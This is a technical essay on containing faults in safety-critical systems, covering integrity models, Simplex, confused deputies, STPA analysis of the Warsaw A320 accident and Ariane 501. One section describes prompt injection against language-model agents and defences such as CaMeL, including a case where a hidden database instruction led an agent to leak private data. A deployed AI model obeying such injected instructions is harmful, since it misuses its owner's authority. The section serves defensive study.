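Engineers who rely on partitions reply that designers can restrict or validate whatever crosses a boundary. Rushby wanted errors to be detectable at a component's interface before they spread to other components. Computer security researchers have developed several ways to control what crosses a boundary, which differ mainly in how much data they let through.

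Kenneth Biba, of the research organisation MITRE, proposed the strictest rule in the 1970s. Every program and every piece of data has an integrity level, and a program may not read data from a lower level or write data to a higher one. If integrity levels follow assurance levels, the level A thrust controller may not read the level C oil monitor at all. This keeps the controller from acting on a false reading of 90°C, but it also cuts off the true temperature. The designers must either do without the reading or raise the monitor, and everything the monitor reads, to level A, which gives up much of the saving that partitioning was meant to bring.

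Biba also described a milder rule, under which a program may read data of lower integrity, but its own integrity level then drops to match. This rule suits a word processor better than a thrust controller, which could no longer control the engine after reading an oil temperature with a lower integrity level.

Either rule would have accepted the faulty data on Flight 72. The air data units and the flight control computers had the same integrity level, so Biba's rule would have let every spike through. An integrity level describes how far to trust the source of a value, but a trusted source can still have a hardware fault.

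In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson proposed a more permissive model based on commercial accounting. It protects important data by allowing only certified procedures to change them. Data from outside, such as figures that a clerk types in, start out unprotected. A certified procedure that takes in such data must either turn them into valid protected data or reject them, and it must be certified to do so for every possible input.

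Using a small level A procedure to check a less assured program's answer can save work when the answer is much easier to check than to produce. For example, the less assured program could search for the best route across a mountain range, and the level A procedure could check that the route stays above the terrain. Checking the oil temperature doesn't save work in the same way, because a validator without its own temperature sensor or other evidence about the oil can check only the reading's range, age and rate of change, and a slow drift passes those checks.

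Covering every possible input is also hard when the order and timing of inputs matter. The A330's filter was in effect an upgrading procedure, since it took possibly faulty readings and produced a value that the flight controls would trust. It compared three values 25 times a second, so it made 30 comparisons during a 1.2-second hold. With 13 bits for each angle, those readings total 3 × 13 × 30 = 1,170 bits, which allows more than 10³⁵⁰ different sequences, far too many to test. A mathematical proof could cover them by treating similar sequences together, but someone would first have to state the right property, for example that no single unit can move the result by more than one degree.

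Éric Totel and colleagues adapted these ideas in 1998 for computers that run programs of different criticality. In their model, as in Biba's, a component normally reads only from components at its own level or above. Some services that keep no memory between requests can serve clients at any level, but a result is only as trustworthy as the lowest-level data that went into it. Data can move up a level only through a *validation object*, which uses a fault-tolerance technique such as comparing several independent sources.

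Three level C oil monitors could therefore supply a level A controller through a validation object that picks the middle reading. Suppose each monitor has its own sensor, which gives a dangerously false reading in one hour out of 100,000. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two are wrong in the same hour is about 3 × (10⁻⁵)², or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If all three monitors read the same sensor, the probability rises to 10⁻⁵, about 33,000 times higher, and the validation object receives three matching false readings when that sensor fails. The model is useful because it shows where validation has to happen, but the designers still have to pay for the extra sensors and monitors, develop the validation object to level A, and justify the claim of independence.

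### Simplex, a simple controller in reserve

Designers can also accept that a complex component will sometimes give bad commands, and limit the damage those commands do. Simplex, a design Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, does this with two controllers. The complex controller runs the system most of the time because it performs better. The simple one, which engineers can analyse thoroughly, is the backup. A small decision program monitors the system and switches to the simple controller before the complex one can do harm. Sha's example from aviation was the Boeing 777, whose advanced control laws had a simpler backup based on those of the 747.

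Engineers first work out the *recovery region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. In a linear system, this can be an ellipsoid around the desired state, defined by xᵀPx ≤ 1. The vector x lists the state variables, such as speed and angle, and engineers choose the matrix P so that xᵀPx always decreases under the simple controller. The decision software must switch to the simple controller before the system leaves the region. The simple controller, the decision software and whatever separates them from the complex controller need high assurance, but the complex controller may need much less.

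A water tank shows how the switching works. The water must not rise above 100 centimetres. The complex controller can raise it by at most 2 centimetres per second, the decision software checks the level once a second, and the simple controller takes three seconds to close the inlet valve. The water can therefore rise by up to 8 centimetres after the last check that found it safe, so the decision software must switch to the simple controller at 92 centimetres. This limit works whether the complex controller keeps the valve open because of a bug or because it received a false forecast of water use.

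A false level reading is more serious if both controllers and the decision software rely on the same sensor. If the sensor reads 10 centimetres too low, the real level is 102 centimetres when the decision software switches. The simple controller's proof holds only if the level reading is accurate, so it offers no protection here. The designers can install a separate sensor for the decision software, but this adds cost, and the second sensor must not share the first one's faults. They can also switch at 82 centimetres to allow for errors of up to 10 centimetres, but this loses a tenth of the tank's capacity and doesn't protect against larger errors.

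Simplex works best when a complex controller misuses good data. It also adds a component that can take control from whoever has it, and false data can cause that component to act when it should not. The A330's stall protection, which is meant to override pilots who are about to stall the airplane, had this role on Flight 72. The pilots were flying safely, but the protection acted on a false angle of attack. MCAS, the automatic trim function on the Boeing 737 MAX, was dangerous for a similar reason. Allowing the captain's sidestick to override the A330's protection might have shortened the pitch-down, but it would also have removed the protection from pilots who were about to stall.

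## The confused deputy: privileged programs that act on untrusted requests

A less assured program can do harm through a permitted channel without sending false data, by asking a more privileged program to do something the less assured program isn't allowed to do. If the privileged program complies, security engineers call it a *confused deputy*, because it acts for someone else but uses its own authority when it should use the requester's. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short, self-described "nearly true" story about Tymshare, which rented out computer time in the 1970s.

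### How a compiler overwrote the billing file

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The company later made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, it gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also contained BILL, which held customers' billing information.

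1. A user ran the compiler and gave BILL as the name of the debugging file.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing information, which was lost.

No step violated memory isolation, so a memory management unit would have blocked nothing. The user did not alter the compiler's code or data, and the file name arrived as an ordinary argument. The compiler accessed the disk through the operating system, which applied its access rules correctly. Running the compiler on its own computer would not have helped either, as long as it kept the licence and accepted file names from users.

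Hardy considered having the compiler check the name, but every version of the check had a problem. The compiler could not refuse files in other directories, because users had good reasons to put output there. It could not refuse everything in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to files there. If it refused only BILL, the other sensitive files would still be exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

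According to Hardy, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when first written and became wrong when the compiler received the licence. To notice the problem, whoever granted the licence would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Tymshare's first remedy was a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and the user's. A request to open BILL with the user's authority would then fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and authority over things other than files needed separate mechanisms. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, with 14 "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote them down.

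### What makes a deputy confused

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines a deputy as a program that must manage authority from more than one source. A deputy is confused if someone manipulates it into misusing that authority. At Tymshare, the company gave the compiler authority to write to BILL. A user who could not have overwritten the file alone instructed the compiler to write to it, which the compiler would not otherwise have done.

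The billing information could also have been damaged in other ways, which need different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | A user names BILL as the output file, and the compiler uses its licence to overwrite it | Open the output file with the user's authority |
| Bad data | The accounting program receives a wrong running time and records the wrong charge | Check the running time against another source |
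| Bug in the privileged program | The compiler writes its statistics to BILL instead of STAT, whatever the user asks for | Correct the compiler |
| Stolen credentials | A user logs in with an administrator's password and edits BILL directly | Change the password and protect it better |

The file name in Hardy's story was accurate, so checks for false or outdated values would have passed it. The user never obtained the compiler's licence, so there was no stolen credential to cancel. A confused deputy is harder to distinguish from a bug, since the compiler's mix-up of its two authorities could be called a bug. However, the original operating system gave the compiler no way to specify which authority to use, so the compiler's programmers could not have fixed the problem properly by themselves.

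*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) gives a broader, formal definition. A program is free of the problem if, for every item an attacker wants to change, the attacker either cannot affect the item's final value or could have written that value directly. By this definition, a thrust controller that acts on a false oil temperature is also a confused deputy, because the oil monitor affects a fuel valve that it is not permitted to operate. The definition lets designers exempt influence they intend, such as the effect of a program's length on the customer's bill. Designers still have to decide which influences to exempt, because partitioning does not determine this.

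A bug can confuse a deputy as easily as an attacker can. In a hypothetical airplane, a level A storage partition keeps files for every other partition, following Rushby's advice that one partition should own a shared device and serve the rest. The files include the engine calibration and a level D maintenance log. Because of a bug, the maintenance logger sends the storage partition a request to write the next log entry to the calibration file. If the storage partition checks only its own permission to write to that file, not the logger's, it will overwrite the calibration. A bug in level D software will then have damaged level A data without breaching a partition.

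A conventional engineer would probably have the storage partition check which client sent each request, and rely on level A reviews to catch a missing check. This works well when clients contact the partition directly, but less well if the logger sends its entries through a formatting service that also handles calibration updates. When a request to change the calibration arrives, the partition can identify only the formatting service as the sender, and that service is allowed to make the change.

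### Ambient authority, access lists and capabilities

Most operating systems protect a file with an *access list*, which records who may use the file and how. A program requests the file by name, without specifying which permission it is relying on, and the operating system checks whether it has permission. Miller and colleagues call this *ambient authority*, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door without a key that opens by itself for anyone who is worthy.

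Partitions have ambient authority too. A partition may use every address and device in its table at any time, no matter whose request it is handling.

A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The operating system keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data, so a program cannot forge one. A program can get a capability only by creating the resource or by receiving the capability from a program that already has it.

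With capabilities, Hardy's compiler would work differently:

1. Tymshare gives the compiler a capability to write to STAT, and to nothing else in SYSX.
2. The user passes the compiler a capability for the debugging file along with the request.
3. The compiler uses the user's capability to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics.

The user cannot pass a capability for BILL without having one. Typing the file's name has no effect, because the compiler no longer opens files by name. The compiler also doesn't need a list of sensitive files, so Tymshare can add new ones to SYSX without changing the compiler.

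Unix does something similar when a user redirects a program's output to a file. The shell opens the file with the user's permissions and passes the program a file descriptor, which Miller and colleagues consider nearly equivalent to a capability. But Unix also has *setuid* programs, which temporarily lend privileges to their users, much as Hardy's compiler did. Bishop (1987), in *How To Write a Setuid Program*, counted them among the hardest programs to write.

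### Cross-site request forgery

Web browsers can also become confused deputies. When someone logs in to a bank's website, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that identifies the session. Browsers traditionally attached the cookie to every later request to that site, even if a different site had caused the request. A malicious page could therefore make the browser request a transfer under the customer's login, and the bank would carry it out because the cookie was valid. This attack is called *cross-site request forgery*, and Rajani and colleagues list it among the common confused deputy attacks.

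The browser's isolation works throughout the attack, stopping the malicious page from reading the bank's pages. But the attacker only needs to send a request, and browsers let sites send requests to one another because links and embedded images depend on it.

The bank usually defends itself by putting a secret random number in its transfer form and rejecting any request without it. The malicious page cannot include the number because the browser's isolation stops it from reading the form. The number works somewhat like a capability, since it arrives with the request and shows that the request came from the bank's own page. This defence depends on isolation, but isolation does not protect the bank unless the bank also checks the number.

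The number doesn't stop *clickjacking*, another attack on the same list. The malicious page places the bank's real page, made invisible, over a button that the customer wants to press. The customer's click sends a genuine request from the bank's own page, with the correct number. To stop this, the bank has to prevent other sites from embedding its pages.

### What capabilities cannot prevent

Suppose an accountant who maintains BILL, and has a capability to write to it, runs Hardy's compiler. If the accountant passes that capability to the compiler by mistake, the compiler still destroys the billing information. It does not count as a confused deputy this time, because the accountant could have overwritten the file directly.

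This limitation is more serious for safety than for security. Security engineers can often deny dangerous authority to the people who would misuse it, but many safety-critical components need that authority. A thrust controller must be able to operate the fuel valve, and the A330's flight control computers were authorized to move the elevators on Flight 72. A capability authorizes a component to give a command whether or not the command is safe at that moment, so it does not rule out unsafe control actions.

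Capabilities can still make such accidents rarer by limiting how much authority each component has, and for how long. Miller and colleagues describe how to make access revocable. The owner of a resource passes on a capability for a forwarder, a small program that relays requests until the owner turns it off. Designers could give an airplane's maintenance software access to the thrust reversers through a forwarder that the airplane turns off before take-off, so the software could not deploy them in flight. This works only if the designers foresee that particular danger and the signal that the airplane is about to take off is accurate.

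Capabilities do not even prevent every confused deputy attack. Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities prevent attacks in which the requester chooses the resource, as Hardy's user did. But capabilities do not necessarily help if the deputy already holds the capability and the requester influences only what the deputy writes. For example, a web server may copy a visitor's text into a database that the visitor cannot change directly.

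Capabilities would be enough to prevent confused deputy attacks if no deputy ever held one for anything an attacker wanted to change, but Rajani and colleagues concluded that this restriction would make their programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. In a post in *Confused deputy*, an online discussion of capability systems, one writer also concedes that many normal deputies cannot meet the strict condition for immunity, but expects most of them to be safe anyway.

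Rajani and colleagues also proved that tracking where data came from can prevent all the attacks in their model. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, including through "if" statements, and blocks writing the value to anything that source may not change. This takes more computing time and, like Biba's integrity rules, blocks true readings from less trusted sources unless the designers make an exception.

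### Language models that read untrusted text

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send email or make payments. In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page or message the agent reads, and the agent may follow them using its owner's authority. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The models process instructions and data as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them. David C therefore doubts that developers will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises them to limit what an agent can do after reading untrusted text.

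CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, puts the security boundary outside its language models. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted text but cannot use tools. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and checks the labels before any tool acts on the value.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, while an undefended agent completed 84%. Later reruns found a larger drop in tasks completed. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking tasks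 with its label checks on, about half as many as with them off. Developers of competing systems ran both of these later tests, and the models and tasks varied, so the typical drop is uncertain.

Garby and colleagues' agent completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The agent runs on software with a computer-checked proof that labels follow data correctly. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The labels could not prevent these attacks because the task required the agent to trust the file.

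Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved that withdrawing tools from an agent as soon as it first reads untrusted text prevents additional data leaks, under stated assumptions, if the withdrawal is permanent and covers every tool an injected instruction could use. But such an agent could not answer an email after reading it, and the proof does not cover harmful actions that don't leak data.

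Protecting each agent separately may not protect a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL without its optional label checks. One read a database containing a hidden instruction, and another copied a summary of the results into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and sent private data to an outsider. Sending instructions and data through separate channels prevented this. In a larger test with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time against unprotected agents, 0.2% against individually protected ones, and never with separate channels.

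## Unsafe commands from components that work as specified

A component can also give a dangerous command even when its data are accurate and no other program has misdirected it. Its requirements may call for that command, or fail to call for a safe one, in a situation their writers did not foresee. Leveson uses cases like this to object to premise 3, the claim that an assured component is safe if it meets its specification.

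In a handbook for engineers, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a navy pilot who followed a test plan by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. The weapons software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed, and apparently nobody involved knew this. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software made a substitution, as its designers intended, and fired a live missile from a better position.

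### Reliability, safety and control

Reliability is the probability that a component meets its requirements for a given time under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents. The missile software was dangerous even though it was reliable. A railway signal that drops to "stop" whenever its cable breaks may be unreliable and still safe. Engineers often make a system more reliable by adding copies of its parts, but a second copy of the missile software would have selected the same live missile.

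Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), attributes accidents to inadequate control of the system's behaviour. Leveson's *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* contrasts this with the traditional view of accidents as chains of failures. STAMP still covers component failures, because designers have to control them, for example by providing a backup for a processor that may burn out. It also covers harmful interactions between working components. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) maintains that accidents caused by such interactions are increasing, though many losses still come from component failures.

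The model has three main concepts. A *safety constraint* is a condition the system must satisfy, for example that an airplane's engines never produce reverse thrust in flight. A *control structure* is the hierarchy of people, organisations and machines that enforce the constraints. Each controller in it sends commands to the level below and receives feedback from that level. A *process model* is a controller's representation of the state of what it controls. A thermostat's process model contains little more than the room temperature and the setting, while a pilot's contains much more. If the process model is wrong, a controller can follow its rules exactly and still give the wrong command.

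STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis built on this model. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Find the scenarios that could cause those actions, or could stop a safe command from taking effect.

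A landing accident in Warsaw in 1993, which Leveson often uses as an example, shows what each step contributes.

### Lufthansa Flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One of the two pilots and one passenger died, and 51 people were seriously injured.

The pilots had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so they flew faster than normal for safety. At 50 feet they were about 29 knots above the reference speed of 130 knots. The tower had reported a wind from ahead and to the right, but a storm front was crossing the airport, and at touchdown the airplane had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above its limit of 10. The pilots banked to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right main wheels touched first.

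The A320 has three ways to slow down on a runway. Spoilers are panels on top of the wings that reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the ground. Thrust reversers turn part of the engines' thrust forwards. The third is the wheel brakes. Spoilers fully extended for landing, or reverse thrust, could be catastrophic in the air, so the airplane's automatic systems allowed them only after detecting a landing. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

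- The spoilers extended if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs had compressed, which took a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each. They also extended if the main wheels on both sides were turning at a speed equivalent to more than 72 knots.
- The reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers had compressed.
- The brakes worked once the wheels on both sides had reached 80% of a computed reference speed. (Elsewhere, the commission gives this threshold as 72 knots.)

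The flight recorder shows how long these conditions took to come true on the 2,800-metre runway.

| Time | Distance along runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | The right main wheels touch at a ground speed of 170 knots |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | The nose wheels touch |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | The pilots select full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | The left shock absorber compresses |
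| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | The spoilers are fully out |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | The reversers reach full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | The airplane leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| 15:34:22 | 2,890 m | It hits the embankment |

The airplane travelled 755 metres, more than a quarter of the runway, between the first contact and the compression of the left shock absorber. The pilots had tried the wheel brakes right after the first contact, without effect.

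*Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) explains why the delay was so long. The airplane weighed almost 59 tonnes, but at 152 knots the wings were still carrying 51.5 tonnes. That left 7.3 tonnes on the wheels, but compressing both shock absorbers took 12.6 tonnes. Leyman estimated that even with level wings, the airplane would have needed about four seconds to slow down enough. The alternative condition for the spoilers was not met either, because the tyres were sliding on a layer of water (*aquaplaning*) and the wheels did not spin up.

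The sensors in Warsaw gave accurate readings, unlike the air data unit on Qantas Flight 72. The left shock absorber was uncompressed, and the wheels were turning too slowly. The designers had treated these signals as reliable evidence of whether the airplane had landed, but the signals were not reliable evidence in this landing.

The software also met its specification. The spoilers stayed in for nine seconds while neither condition for extending them was met. Then both shock absorbers compressed, and the spoilers were fully out two seconds later. *Reliability requirements*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, likewise describes the braking software as operating according to its specification.

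The accident did not involve a breach of partitioning either. The rules explain the delay without any program overwriting another's memory, taking its processor time or operating its devices. The signals from the landing gear arrived over permitted channels. If Airbus had put the spoiler, reverser and brake functions on three separate computers and developed each to the highest level, each computer would have applied the same rule to the same signals, and the airplane would still have run off the runway.

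### The hazards and the control structure

For the first step of STPA, the losses are deaths, injuries and damage to the airplane. Leveson identifies the hazard in Warsaw as inadequate deceleration after landing. Leveson and Thomas advise against listing "brake failure" as a hazard, because it is only one possible cause, and analysts who start from it may overlook a landing in which the brakes work properly. The analysis also needs a second hazard, loss of controlled flight, because the devices that stop the airplane on the ground can make it crash if they activate in flight.

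Each hazard implies a constraint. The airplane must slow down enough after landing and stay under control in flight. The A320's designers had clearly thought hard about the second constraint, but the rules they wrote to satisfy it made the first harder to satisfy.

The second step is the control structure. For this landing it has four levels:

- The control tower gives wind reports and permission to land, and the airline sets approach speeds in its manual.
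- The pilots fly the airplane, press the brake pedals, and select spoilers and reverse thrust.
- The braking logic decides whether to carry out the pilots' selections.
- The spoilers, reversers and brakes slow the airplane.

Feedback travels upwards. The braking logic receives signals from the shock absorbers and wheels, and the pilots have their instruments and the feel of the touchdown. Even this simple structure reveals a weakness. The pilots could command the spoilers and reversers only through the braking logic, and the Main Commission confirmed that they could not override it in an emergency.

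The top level had problems too. The tower's wind data were out of date. Lufthansa's manual let pilots add up to 20 knots to the normal approach speed in wind shear, while Airbus's manual allowed up to 15. Leyman calculated that the landing logic would work up to 23 knots above that speed, which left a margin of 8 knots under Airbus's limit but only 3 under Lufthansa's.

### Four types of unsafe control action

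In the third step, analysts take each command in the control structure and consider four ways it could be unsafe. They must also specify the context, because hardly any command is always dangerous. Reverse thrust, for example, is useful on a runway but could be fatal at cruising altitude.

| Type | Example for this landing | Did it happen in Warsaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The pilots do not abandon the landing when too little runway remains | Yes |
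| Given when hazardous | The braking logic deploys the reversers in flight | No |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The braking logic extends the spoilers many seconds after touchdown | Yes |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The automatic brakes release while the airplane is still moving fast | No |

The second type includes commands of the wrong size or direction, such as a command to brake too weakly or on one side only. The fourth type applies only to commands that last for some time.

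The first row concerns the pilots, who did not abandon the landing. The Main Commission concluded that doing so was justified and still feasible. It named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and the aircraft's design as a contributing factor. STPA treats people and software alike at this step, so the pilots' omission and the late spoilers appear in the same table.

Analysts then turn each unsafe action into a constraint on the controller. The third row becomes a rule that the braking logic must extend the spoilers within a certain number of seconds of touchdown. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" (to be determined) for the number, which engineers must calculate from the airplane's speed and the runway's length. At the speed of this landing, each second of delay used up about 85 metres of runway.

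### From the scenario to a better constraint

The constraint still doesn't help a programmer much, because the A320's designers presumably also wanted the spoilers to extend promptly. The fourth step is to find out why the spoilers might not do so. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for an unsafe command: the controller fails, its rules are wrong, another controller gives it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong.

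In Warsaw the process model was wrong. For this purpose it consisted of one fact, whether the airplane was on the ground. The scenario runs as follows:

1. The airplane lands fast, with a tailwind, on one main leg and a flooded runway.
2. The wings still carry most of the weight, so the shock absorbers do not both compress. The tyres slide on the water, so the wheels do not spin up.
3. The process model therefore still shows the airplane as flying.
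4. The braking logic keeps the spoilers in and ignores the command for reverse thrust.
5. Because the spoilers stay in, the wings go on carrying most of the weight, and the second shock absorber stays uncompressed until the airplane has slowed down by other means.

The scenario is worse than a simple delay because the logic would not extend the spoilers until there was weight on the wheels, and extending the spoilers is normally how a plane puts weight on its wheels.

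The pilots' process model was wrong in a different way. They knew they had landed, but the firm contact of the right wheels made them wrongly think both sides were down. In Leveson's other example, a Tupolev Tu-204 landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, and its reversers also stayed shut. The pilots assumed the reversers were deploying as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the airplane forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

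Thomas has formalized part of the analysis in logic, which also helps identify what went wrong at Warsaw. Let HP(h, a, c) mean that giving command a in context c causes hazard h, and let HNP(h, a, c) mean that withholding it does. For a set of requirements to be consistent, HP and HNP must never both be true for the same command and context, even for different hazards, because otherwise the controller would have no safe choice.

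For the command to extend the spoilers, HP is true in flight and HNP is true just after landing. These are different contexts, so the requirements pass the check. But the braking logic distinguished the two contexts only by its two conditions for extending the spoilers, and for nine seconds after touchdown in Warsaw both conditions were false, as they are in flight. If c stands for these conditions instead of the airplane's real state, HP and HNP are both true for "shock absorbers not both compressed, wheels slow". No rule based only on those two conditions could have been safe in both situations. The individual signals did differ from those in flight, because the right shock absorber had compressed, but the shock absorber condition required both to be compressed.

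A more useful constraint is therefore that the braking logic must recognise a landing on one main leg, on a flooded runway, at the highest speed the manuals allow. Designers could satisfy it in several ways. According to Leyman, the larger A330 and A340 required contact by only one main leg and the nose wheels. In Warsaw, that rule would have triggered the spoilers six seconds and almost 500 metres earlier. Airbus later lowered the load threshold from 6.3 to 2 tonnes. The Main Commission recommended that Airbus also consider an emergency override, but an override would let pilots deploy the reversers in flight by mistake. Designers therefore have to check each proposed fix against the four types of unsafe command again.

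How much the logic mattered in this accident is debatable. Leyman calculated that the airplane needed about 3,160 metres to stop. Without the delay it would have needed 2,745 metres, only 55 metres less than the runway's length, and Leyman had to estimate some aerodynamic figures. If the pilots had kept to Lufthansa's speed and tailwind limits and landed with level wings, both shock absorbers would have compressed and the airplane would have stopped in 2,225 metres. Without aquaplaning, it would have needed about 2,350 metres. Leyman saw little use in looking for a single cause. This fits STAMP fairly well, but it also means Leveson's account of the accident, which concentrates on the reversers, leaves out much of what went wrong.

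### Is this only a requirements error under a new name?

A conventional engineer could reply that the requirements for the Warsaw braking logic were wrong, which aviation already calls a development error. Software engineers also had the concepts needed to describe the mistake. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) distinguishes a requirement, which is a condition in the world outside the machine, from a specification, which tells programmers what to build without their having to know any more about that world.

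In the Warsaw accident, the requirement was that the spoilers extend when the airplane has landed and not before. The specification was that they extend when the shock absorbers compress or the wheels spin up. The two are equivalent only if these signals appear promptly on every landing and never in flight. The software satisfied the specification, but that assumption about the signals was false. This explanation doesn't need STAMP, process models or unsafe control actions.

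The objection is right about the braking logic, but a requirements error is only one possible cause of an unsafe control action, which is a dangerous command or omission. Other causes include a broken controller, a false sensor reading or a pilot's mistake. The nose-down command on Qantas Flight 72 was an unsafe control action that began with false data.

Leveson and Thomas could also accept the objection and reply that calling something a requirements error does not help anyone find it. Reviewers who compare code with its requirements will not notice that a requirement is wrong, and those who review the requirements themselves may not know where to start. STPA gives them a list of commands, four ways for each to be unsafe, and a set of possible causes to work through. It also makes them consider the system as a whole. *Requirement Generation* (2018), by engineers from Embraer and a co-author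 at MIT, describes how the decision to allow reverse thrust can depend on speed from the air data system, weight from the landing gear and spoiler position from the flight controls. If a different team specifies each system, every team may do its work correctly without anyone examining the combined rule.

I find this reply mostly convincing, with two reservations.

STPA has not always been applied systematically. *Generating Formal Model-Based Safety Requirements for Complex, Software- and Human-Intensive Systems* describes earlier applications as ad hoc, without rigorous procedures, and offers a formal method as the remedy. Other systematic methods also exist. The computer scientist Ladkin rewrote the A320 crew manual's description of the braking systems as formal diagrams, which exposed ambiguities and gaps. However, even a complete and unambiguous formal description can contain a false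 assumption about wet runways.

The Warsaw accident cannot show that STPA would have found the problem in advance, because Leveson and Thomas wrote their worked example 25 years later and describe the accident in their introduction. The example does list aquaplaning and crosswind landings among the reasons a braking controller might not detect a touchdown. They also report that STPA has found more causes than older methods in every comparison, but how much this proves depends on how well those comparisons were designed.

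### What STPA does not provide

STPA is a worst-case method that does not estimate probabilities, so analysts record an unsafe control action even if a safeguard would probably prevent the accident. Leveson and Thomas defend this choice by arguing that nobody can know the likelihood of a hazard before the design exists, or even afterwards if the system depends heavily on software. They add that people are bad at estimating the likelihood of unusual events, and report seeing real projects dismiss plausible hazards as extremely unlikely.

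Designers still have to make choices that depend on likelihood. Lowering the load threshold on the A320 makes late braking rarer but may also make it easier for a faulty signal to release the spoilers in flight. Designers can use STPA to identify both dangers, but not to determine which is more frequent. They also cannot use it alone to show that a catastrophic failure condition meets the limit of about one in a billion flight hours. Leveson lists better estimates of likelihood among the goals of current research.

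STPA also does not guarantee that analysts have listed every command, context and cause, and some of the handbook's lists of causes end in "etc." Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", which is plausible only as a claim about the classification. A command is either given or not, and a given command can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration.

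Formal methods can check every combination of the conditions that analysts have named. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the runway is wet and whether each shock absorber has compressed, give 32 contexts, or 128 entries for one command with four types. Fifteen conditions give 32,768 contexts, which a computer can check easily. But if the analysts leave out the wet runway, the computer will check only the remaining combinations and miss the accident.

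The control structure also leaves out some hazards by design, because it represents commands and information. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire might spread between them. An analyst could draw a correct control structure for Concorde without learning that a burst tyre can pierce a fuel tank, so engineers still need a separate analysis of where the parts are and what happens when one breaks.

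## Why separately built components fail together

The fourth premise of the containment argument is that separated components fail independently. This is false if the components share a mistake and the same event exposes it in each of them. Two separate units for the same job failed this way on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5.

### Ariane 501

The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, units that measure the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup, with identical hardware and software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives this sequence:

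1. About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition command, the backup unit tried to convert a 64-bit number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large. The software raised an error and shut the processor down, as its specification required.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed in the same way.
3. The main computer could not switch to the backup, which had already stopped. The active unit was now sending a diagnostic pattern, and the main computer read it as flight data.
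4. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20° away from its direction of travel, and the air tore it apart.

The number that overflowed was related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It came from a calculation that aligned the unit before launch and had no use in flight. On Ariane 4, engineers had let the calculation run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that they could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. Ariane 4 never gained horizontal velocity fast enough to cause an overflow in that time, but Ariane 5 gained it five times faster.

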